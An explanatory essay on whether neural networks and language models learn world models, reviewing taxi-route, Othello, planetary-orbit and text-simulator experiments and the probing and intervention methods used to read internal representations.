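Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Their program kept the real intersections and invented a street only when a route made no sense without one. For the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers mislabelled streets in correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just isolated ones.

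That control does not cover a taxi driver who has a perfect map but is mistaken about where he is. All his later turns may be right for the place he thinks he has reached, and a program that fits them to his real position will draw impossible streets.

In the detour experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one. When they replaced 1% of turns, always with the legal turn the network rated least likely, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. Typical routes in its training data have about 40 turns, so roughly a third of routes would have included a detour (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make nearly every affected route invalid. The network trained on random routes did far better, still completing about half of its routes when the researchers replaced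 three-quarters of turns in the same way.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Learned networks can pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues examined two networks trained on Othello moves. The one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and it kept making legal moves after some of its moves were replaced. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games remained legal when random moves replaced 10% of its own. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games include only a small part of what the rules allow.

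The researchers also tested eight general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" allow the same two arrangements, so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

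These scores make GPT-4's individual answers look worse than they were, because each pair of descriptions came with five further statements and a single disagreement failed the pair. If GPT-4 had made independent errors in 16% of its judgements, its two judgements of the same statement would have agreed 73% of the time, and its judgements of all five statements would have agreed 21% of the time. A 16% error rate is still poor for puzzles this small, and it suggests that GPT-4 was not simply listing the possible arrangements and checking each statement against them.

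### What lowers a compression score

The Manhattan test was even stricter, because it sampled 30 continuations and failed a pair of journeys if any one of them did not match. A network with mismatches in only 2.3% of continuations, spread evenly over the city, would score 0.50, like the network trained on random routes. Rare, evenly spread mismatches can't explain the score of the network trained on shortest routes, though. They would have brought it close to zero when the number of samples rose from 10 to 30, but it fell only from 0.14 to 0.10, so the network's failures must have been common at most intersections.

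The scores also depend on the threshold for accepting a move. At 0.01%, the network trained on random routes scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall, close to the scores of a correct map. At 0.0001%, its compression rose to 0.99, but its recall fell to 0.11 because it accepted moves that no street allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and offers a method for testing networks without them.

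A probability threshold also conflates whether a move is possible with whether it is likely. Someone who had a perfect map and gave only shortest routes would put almost no probability on driving the wrong way down Broadway's side streets to make a loop, even where the law allowed it. So even with a perfect map, the network trained on shortest routes would have had low distinction recall. It should still have scored well on compression, because the shortest route from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

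*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines the internals of a network trained on taxi routes to find out why compression fails. The study kept each pair of opening journeys fixed and moved the destination farther away. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the correct shared intersection could still be decoded from the network after both openings in 99.8% of conditions. The network therefore represented the two journeys as having met, but later lost track of the taxi during the long and unusual continuations. Compression fell as illegal moves increased, with a correlation of −0.957 over seven ranges of distance.

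This changes how to interpret the Manhattan result. A false entry in the network's transition model, such as a nonexistent street at an intersection, would cause the same mistake on every journey through that intersection and leave compression intact. Low compression means that the network's answer depends on the route the taxi has taken, which suggests that the network keeps an unreliable record of the taxi's position. Some of the trouble was therefore in tracking position, even though the drawing of impossible streets makes it look as though the network had learned the wrong map.

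Other retests changed how the network is trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares four training methods on random Manhattan routes. Next-latent prediction, which also trains the network to predict its own next internal state, reached the highest compression score, 0.71, and produced a map closer to the real one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports better compression when a network is trained to predict several tokens ahead. Because these networks were trained on taxi routes, the results don't establish how current chatbots would score, but they do show that the incoherence reported in 2024 was not a fixed property of networks that learn from sequences.

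### Predicting orbits without forces

A system can keep a consistent record of where things are without including the law that governs their motion. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses and the distance between them, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would also learn Newton's law.

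They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect on systems it had not seen, with *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict forces. They supplied 1% of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and the network predicted the rest badly.

In a larger experiment with thousands of simulated systems, the researchers used a program to search for short formulas that fit the network's predictions. One of the formulas was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to an "oracle", a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar known cases.

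The paper reports a different formula for each of five "galaxies", but this is not evidence for its conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a new law for each. According to the paper's appendix, each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one network made all of the predictions. The five formulas are most likely unrelated because no short formula fits those predictions well. The result is still a failure to find Newton's law.

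The oracle also had an unfair advantage. The simulated planets were so light compared with their suns that their masses barely affected their orbits, so a network given only positions could hardly work out a planet's mass, and the force is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. The formula they recovered was *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*), which grows with one mass and shrinks with distance but is still wrong. The objection also can't explain the network's failure on our solar system, because the researchers rescaled the forces in that test so that the planets' masses no longer mattered.

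### Measuring what a network finds easy to learn

The force test is one example of a more general test of inductive bias. Any system that learns from a few examples must guess about cases it has not seen, and its inductive bias is its tendency to guess in some ways rather than others. A network that has learned the town's map should tend to give the same answer for all journeys that end at the same junction.

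To check this, a tester assigns each junction a 0 or a 1 by tossing a coin. She trains the network on the labels of a few journeys, has it predict the labels of others, and repeats the procedure with fresh copies of the network and new coin tosses. She then checks whether two journeys to Market always get the same label, and whether a journey to Market and a journey to Church get different labels about half the time, as two coin tosses would. Individual predictions don't need to be right, because the training examples may not include every junction. Vafa and colleagues score both checks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information.

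For an object moving along a line of five positions, the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures, although 99.9% of its top-ranked moves were legal. A transformer not trained on any Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

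The network was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained some of their networks to reproduce the board itself, those networks often got discs wrong, but the boards they produced still implied exactly the right set of legal moves. In the town with the closed street, the equivalent would be a network that fails to distinguish Market from Station because only west is open at either. Such a network has a state record that is coarser than the one the tester was looking for but contains what the network needed for its training task.

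### Whether a little further training is a fair test

The test uses few examples because a large number would teach the network the new task from scratch and hide what it knew before. When Vafa and colleagues gave the Othello transformer 500 labelled examples instead of 100, its score for telling different boards apart rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but its score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.70 to 0.58. Training five times longer on the same 100 examples changed almost nothing, so stopping too early does not by itself explain the low scores.

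But the test can miss knowledge that a network has. The same researchers trained networks to say which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer got 95.6% right with earlier training on Othello moves and only 75.4% without it. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught it a lot about the board, even though its inductive-bias scores were no better than those of the untrained transformer. A network does better on coin-toss labels if it recognises when two boards are exactly the same, but it can count discs well if most of its record of the board is right. Across the five types of network, those with better inductive-bias scores tended to do better on tasks like disc counting, so the measure is useful for comparing networks but not for deciding whether one has learned anything about its world.

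Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the 2025 study's decision to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own token. A network set up this way starts training with no information about which bins are close together and has to learn it from data. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network could not find a law that depends on it.

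Liu and colleagues fed their own networks plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up. What these networks learned depended on how much of the past they were given. With a long history, a network fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, it could not do that, and the team found that it represented the forces instead.

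A network may fail a test for Newton's law because it has a different but good model of the orbits. The original task did not require a model of forces, since an ellipse predicts a planet's next position just as well. The failure still matters to anyone who hopes to discover new physics by training a network on observations, because they could not tell from good predictions alone which kind of model the network had learned.

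Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the force task to three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the first network's but still wrong. Newton's law was certainly in all three models' training text, and because the masses are constant within one solar system, using the law required fitting only one number. The result suggests that the models did not recognise when to use the law, or could not carry the calculation through 450 lines, but it is little evidence about whether they had a model of gravity.

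### Language models as simulators

The opposite approach is to train a language model to simulate the environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used text environments in which another program, the agent, types an action such as "open drawer 2" and receives a description of what happens. They trained two small language models, with seven and eight billion weights, to write those descriptions, which amounts to training them directly as transition models.

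In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the trained seven-billion-parameter model reproduced the next description word for word 99.9% of the time. The figure was 98.6% in a simulated science laboratory, 79.1% in an online shop and 70.6% in text adventure games, where several wordings may describe the same state. Models without this training did much worse. The best of them in ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 77.0% after seeing three examples.

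Small errors could still add up over a long session. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks in the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. Averaged over seven agents, this ratio was 0.96 for the household, 0.91 for the laboratory, 0.92 for the adventure games and 0.67 for the shop. The simulator could not predict the shop's search results. When the researchers began each session with real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

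The household and Manhattan studies test different things, so their figures conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues gave the simulator a full description of the house and laboratory at the start, including things the agent could not yet see, whereas the taxi networks had to infer the streets. Their ratio also covers only the actions that agents take, and competent agents take sensible ones. The weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, often wandered off, and its ratio in the laboratory was only 0.70. In a smaller experiment, training the simulator on the behaviour of several agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Random routes had a similar advantage in Manhattan, where variety in the training data also helped the network handle unusual moves.

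Li and colleagues conclude that language models can keep a coherent record of a world over long sessions, but only with enough training on a wide range of behaviour, and less reliably in open-ended settings. Their evidence for this record is behavioural, so it doesn't rule out that the model relies on a very large bag of heuristics. However, the simulator still worked in rooms with new layouts and in new types of room, which memorising individual rooms could not explain.

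*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) scales this approach up, with models trained on more than ten million sessions in seven settings, including command lines, websites and Android phones. It reports that these models simulate the settings better than leading general models do, on a benchmark built by the same team. The benchmark grades most answers against a list of criteria rather than by exact match.

### What a failed test rules out

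Vafa and colleagues set a demanding standard in 2024, under which a network recovers the world only if it is right about every continuation of every history. A network that fails does not have a complete and accurate map that governs all of its answers, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on it when a road is closed. Failure doesn't show that the network has no map. It could have a partial map, a good map on which it tracks its position poorly on unusual routes, or a record that merges states its task never required it to separate.

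A mismatch with the tester's own model also does not always mean that something is missing. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote explicit models of games. Of the 134 game models that ran properly, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference, and the most common difference was added structure. The study suggests that games on which all five language models disagreed probably allowed several reasonable descriptions.

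Behaviour alone would not have shown whether a network had lost track of the taxi's position or had a nonexistent street in its map. In the original Manhattan study, a probe identified the correct intersection 99% of the time from the activations of the network trained on random routes, but that network failed the compression test at half of the states.

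## Probes that read facts about the world from a network's activity

A network that gives inconsistent directions may still keep a good record of where the taxi is. To look for this record with a probe, researchers usually save the list of numbers that one layer computes for the last token of each journey. They label each list with the taxi's true junction, then train the probe on some of the lists and test it on the rest. The network's own weights stay fixed.

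### Reading a map from two numbers

Suppose a network has only two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂ (real networks have thousands), and that journeys in the town of four junctions leave them at these values:

| Junction | *a*₁ | *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Church (northwest) | 2 | 2 |
| Market (northeast) | 3 | 3 |
| Station (southeast) | 2 | 4 |
| Bridge (southwest) | 1 | 3 |

Neither number alone tells us whether the taxi is in the east, because *a*₁ is 2 at both Church and Station, and *a*₂ is 3 at both Market and Bridge. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds a constant:

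*ŷ* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *b*.

The probe has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −2, so it gives 1 at the two eastern junctions and 0 at the two western ones. A second probe, with weights of −0.5 and 0.5 and no constant, gives 1 in the south and 0 in the north. If a new journey leaves the activations at 2.1 and 3.8, the probes give 0.95 and 0.85. Both values are close to 1, which indicates that the taxi is at Station, the south-eastern junction.

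Training finds the weights that minimise Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + λΣ*w*², where *y* is the true value. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training journeys. Researchers usually report *R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)²/Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)² on the test journeys, where *ȳ* is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

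Many researchers prefer linear probes because they can do so little computation of their own. Suppose that *a*₁ is 1 if the taxi started in the east, and *a*₂ is 1 if it has since made an odd number of east–west moves. Each of those moves takes the taxi to the other side of town, so it is now in the east if exactly one of the two numbers is 1. No linear probe gets all four combinations right. A nonlinear probe can, but only by combining the two numbers itself, a step the network hasn't done. Another reason to prefer linear probes is that the network's own layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so they could easily use whatever a linear probe can read.

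Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), by contrast, argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That seems right, but the amount of information is often not what we want to know. The text of a journey already contains everything needed to locate the taxi, so a powerful enough probe could work out the location even if the network had not.

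### Checking that the probe is not doing the work

Even a linear probe may have thousands of weights, enough to memorise a lot. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this memorisation using probes on the language network ELMo. The probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

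Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could also memorise most of the control task's labels.

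Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe memorised. Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, which would do less well on real parts of speech because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. High selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but the probe might be reading something else that usually accompanies the property, which random labels would not reveal.

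Researchers have to design a probe's control around the shortcut they suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written working will help it when copied into another run. States from early in the working help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To check for this, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

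*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews other comparisons. One is to probe an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Such a network preserves much of its input, and probes often do surprisingly well on it, so only the improvement over that score can be credited to training. Another is to probe simpler representations of the words, which matters a great deal for geography. Researchers can also withhold a whole group of cases from the probe's training, such as every place in one country, to see whether the probe has learned more than a list of groups.

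### Beakers and chests

In the simplest case, the probe looks for a fact that changes as the text goes on. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested two language models, BART and T5, on texts that list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. They first trained the models to continue such texts, then trained a linear probe to identify what each beaker held at the end, using only the activations at the words that described what it held at the beginning. In these models, a word's activations also depend on the words after it. They ran a similar test on TextWorld, a text game with doors, keys and chests.

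This table shows the percentage of single objects and of whole scenes that the probe on T5 and three baselines each got completely right.

| | Beakers | Whole beaker scenes | Game objects | Whole game scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

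A sceptic can say that most of the high scores for single objects come from easy cases. In the game, guessing each object's most common state, without using the network, is right 81.8% of the time. For T5, the probe could also read an object's state almost as well from the words for a different object (93.2%) as from the words for the object itself (94.6%), so the game provides little evidence that the model keeps a separate record for each object.

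The beaker results are harder to explain away. The probe scored 75.5%, and 37.3% of the beakers ended up with different contents, so it must have been right about at least a third of the changed beakers even if it made no mistakes about the unchanged ones. It also had to read a beaker's state from the network's activity on the words for that beaker, because it did barely better than guessing when it used the words for other beakers. Most of the ability came from the models' earlier training on ordinary text, since T5 scored 74.1% on single beakers even without the extra training.

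T5 therefore seems to have had a partial record of the scene, although the probe recovered the whole scene only one time in seven. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such models did not reliably write coherent continuations, and they leave open whether errors in the record caused the errors in the text. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) later extended the approach to physical layouts in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, and report that linear probes can decode the positions of objects in synthetic scenes.

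### Latitude, longitude and dates

Other probes look for facts that a model must have learned in training because its input doesn't contain them. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of each name. They did the same for the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. With the largest model, *R*² was 0.91 for the places' coordinates and 0.84 for the years of death. Nonlinear probes were hardly more accurate.

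Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. The model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn where each country lies from its training labels, so that the map would be in the probe rather than the model. They tested this by withholding one country at a time from the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence that the map is in the model, because the model might also store which larger region a place belongs to. A probe trained without Portugal could still put it near Spain if the model records that both are Iberian.

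Barenholtz (2026) made a more damaging comparison in *World Properties without World Models*. He replaced the language model with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. For place names of several words, he averaged the lists. Linear probes on these lists reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Ordinary vocabulary carries information about geography. For example, the lists for eastern places resemble those for British spellings such as "organising", and the lists for southern places resemble the one for "dengue".

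Barenholtz also tried embeddings with one list per Wikipedia article, to separate places that share a name. These reached 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same places and figures, the smallest Llama-2 model reached about 0.90 for coordinates and 0.82 for year of death. Even a score of 0.90 doesn't require precise locations, because always guessing the average position of a place's country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted positions and the true ones was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

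Still, half of the predictions from the language model's activations were within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the article embeddings. The correlations within countries were also low partly because the probe was trained on the whole world, where it reduces its error most by getting countries right. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that linearly identified the country and trained a new probe on what was left, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

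Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probes for smaller areas support the same conclusion. For places in the United States, the largest model's *R*² was 0.86, though knowing the state would account for part of that. For places in New York City it was 0.36, and when the researchers withheld a borough, the error was 0.43, not far from chance. Llama-2 apparently had usable information about the locations of countries and states but very little about the locations of places within the city.

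Word associations and a map are compatible explanations, because a model trained only on text has to learn geography from the way people use words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically how such statistics can arrange word embeddings into maps and timelines, and reports similar arrangements in language models. Barenholtz's results show that successful decoding, even on names the probe has not seen, cannot distinguish a model that reasons about places from a list of word associations. He doesn't claim that language models lack world models. As Gurnee and Tegmark say, coordinates are at most an ingredient of a model that covers causes and change.

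Activations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict which emotion a character in a story feels, even when the writer was forbidden to name it. Barenholtz made the same comparison with static embeddings, using similar stories because the originals are not public. The embeddings identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guesses. A story that never uses the word "grief" can still contain many words that usually appear near it.

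### An ideal observer's beliefs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on sequences from sources they had designed, so they could say in advance what a network ought to represent. Each source has hidden states. An ideal observer knows the source's rules but sees only its tokens, so it assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every token. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

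One simple source repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of ⅓. If the first token is 0, it was either the fixed 0 (probability ⅓) or a random bit that came out as 0 (probability ⅙). The observer therefore gives a probability of ⅔ that the next token is the fixed 1 and ⅓ that it is the fixed 0. If the second token is 1, the observer knows that it was the fixed 1 and that the next token is random.

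The chance that the next token is 0 is now 50%, just as it was at the start. But the observer has learned something, because the token after the random one must be 0. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would have lost this information. In general, if *Tᵢⱼ* is the probability that a source in state *i* emits the token just seen and moves to state *j*, the new belief in state *j* is

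*η′ⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ ηᵢTᵢⱼ* / Σ*ᵢₖ ηᵢTᵢₖ*.

The source Mess3 has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's tokens and fitted a linear probe to predict the ideal observer's beliefs from the transformer's 64 final activations. The fractal appeared in the probe's output, including on the 80% of cases withheld when fitting the probe. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle.

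The fractal might show only that the network had learned to predict well. For Mess3, a linear formula turns the correct next-token probabilities into the belief state, and the network was trained only to produce those probabilities.

Shai and colleagues' second source avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). However, the probe succeeded only when it received the activations of all layers at once, so it could combine information that the network itself may never have brought together. The researchers also did not test whether the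 network updates its beliefs as the ideal observer does.

### Belief states in current language models

These networks were tiny and were trained on only one source. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the experiment to six general language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and versions of Gemma 4, without training them further. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden sources, most of them newly designed, and the model had to infer the pattern from the prompt.

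Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs from the network's activity late in the string, with a best *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and source. Probes trained on shuffled beliefs scored close to zero. For two of the four families of sources, the probes recovered more information about the beliefs than can be recovered linearly from the next-token probabilities. They correctly recovered no extra information for Mess3, where none exists.

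Balcells and colleagues also tried strings in which each letter depended on at most the previous letter. The probes did surprisingly well on these too, so general information about recent letters accounts for some of the high scores. The researchers had chosen sources that the models could predict well. They also warn that linear regression can find apparent structure where there is none, especially when the target is only a few numbers.

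Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters, much like the network that locates a taxi from its last five moves. Yet when Balcells and colleagues trained simple probes to predict the next letter from the activations in each layer, the probes usually predicted better than the model itself. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on the true probabilities, which the model never saw. Even so, the activations contained information that the models' answers did not fully reflect, so an observer judging by behaviour alone would have underestimated what the models had computed.

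*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that Shai and colleagues' experiments used random letters from a designed source, which are far from ordinary language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained models for belief states without specifying the hidden states beforehand. It warns that a group of internal features can form the expected shape merely because each responds to a different kind of context. Only one of the candidates it found had support from both prediction and intervention.

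### Information the network may not use

When a probe beats suitable baselines, the information it reads is present in the activations in an easily readable form. This can undermine the inference that a network lacks information because it gave a wrong answer. If a network outputs the wrong junction while a probe reads the right one from the same activations, the network did not fail for lack of information about where the taxi is.

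A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained networks on data where one property was the same in every example, and so was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the networks' activations. Networks evidently retain some information from their input whether or not it affects their answers. To find out whether the taxi's recorded position affects the directions, researchers have to intervene on the activations that encode it.

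A low probe score does not always mean that the information is missing, although early researchers often read it that way. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built network that perfectly predicts the source with two random bits, even though a linear probe cannot read the belief states from it. Their own trained network would have seemed to lack those belief states if they had probed each layer separately. The choice of token also matters. Gurnee and Tegmark dated newspaper headlines more accurately from the activations at an added full stop than from those at the last word.

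The researcher may also have chosen the wrong property to probe for. A probe trained to distinguish Market from Station would fail on the network that merges them when the street between them is closed, even though that network's record is good enough for its task.

A failed probe is stronger evidence that a network lacks the information when several kinds of probe, applied to every layer, fail on that network and succeed on a similar one. Testing the model with questions also helps. The probe's poor results for places in New York may mean that Llama-2 lacks information about where the Borden Avenue Bridge is, but if the model correctly names nearby streets, the probe has missed information that the model has.

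## Reading and changing the board inside game-playing models

To learn whether a network uses the record that a probe reads, a researcher has to change that record and know how the network's answers should change. For most subjects, the expected change is unclear, as it was for the claim that umbrellas keep people dry.

Board games don't have this difficulty. Anyone can work out the exact position after each move, and the rules determine which moves an altered position would allow. A network also can't memorise every possible game, because there are far too many.

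### A network that sees only lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If black opens on C5, for example, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. A list of moves shows which squares are full but not the colour of the disc on each, because a disc may change colour several times.

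Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network with eight layers and about 25 million weights to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each playable square was one token. The network started with no information that there was a board or that C4 was next to C5. One copy learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 championship games.

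The copy trained on random games ranked an illegal move highest 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that begins with C5, one of black's four possible openings, and trained a new copy on 20 million games from the other three. This copy chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time, even on sequences it could not have seen. Some of the positions occurred in its training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the network receives only moves as input and so could not have looked those positions up.

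The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the percentage of squares they misclassified at the best layer. Classifying every square as empty would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

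The nonlinear probes did badly on the untrained network, so they were not working out the board on their own. The trained networks had evidently computed most of it. The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the trained networks stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

### Changing one disc

Their next experiment tested whether the network uses this record. For example, in the position after black opens on C5, a researcher could choose the disc on D5, which is now black, and ask what white could play if that disc were white. C6 would no longer be legal, because a white disc there would have trapped only the disc on D5. B5, D3 and F5 would become legal, and C4 and E6 would stay legal.

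She runs the network on the original list of moves and stops at the fourth layer. There she calculates the probe's penalty for failing to report a white disc on D5, and shifts the activations in the direction that reduces it:

*x′* = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *x* stands for the activations, *L* for the penalty and α for the size of the step. Training uses the same method to adjust weights, but here the weights stay fixed. She repeats the step until the probe reads "white".

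The next layer also draws on activations from earlier moves, which she has not changed, so it may restore the black disc. She therefore edits the activations again after each layer. At the end, she compares the network's five highest-ranked moves with the five that are legal on the altered board.

Li and colleagues did this for 1,000 positions that could still arise in a legal game after the change. For each position, they took as many of the network's top choices as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal choice leaves out a legal move, so errors come in pairs, and at least 94% of the edited positions must have had none.

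Another 1,000 boards could not occur in any legal game. The C5 example is one of these, because black's disc on C5 has to turn the one on D5 black. On such boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned the legal moves on an impossible board from any game, so it must compute them from its internal record of where the discs are.

The researchers also changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the one trained on championship games, many other squares mattered, as we would expect if it was predicting what a strong player would do.

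### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour, while the network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. In the same test, linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0%.

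Suppose one activation is 1 if the disc on D5 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then 1 means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe for colour would have to reverse its weight after every move, which it cannot do. It can still distinguish occupied squares from empty ones, because the network records that separately. If 53% of squares are empty and the probe guesses the colour of the rest, it will be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, which is close to the measured accuracy.

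The network's way of recording the board suits the game because both players follow the same rules, so one set of calculations can serve both. Someone who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network had hardly any record of the board.

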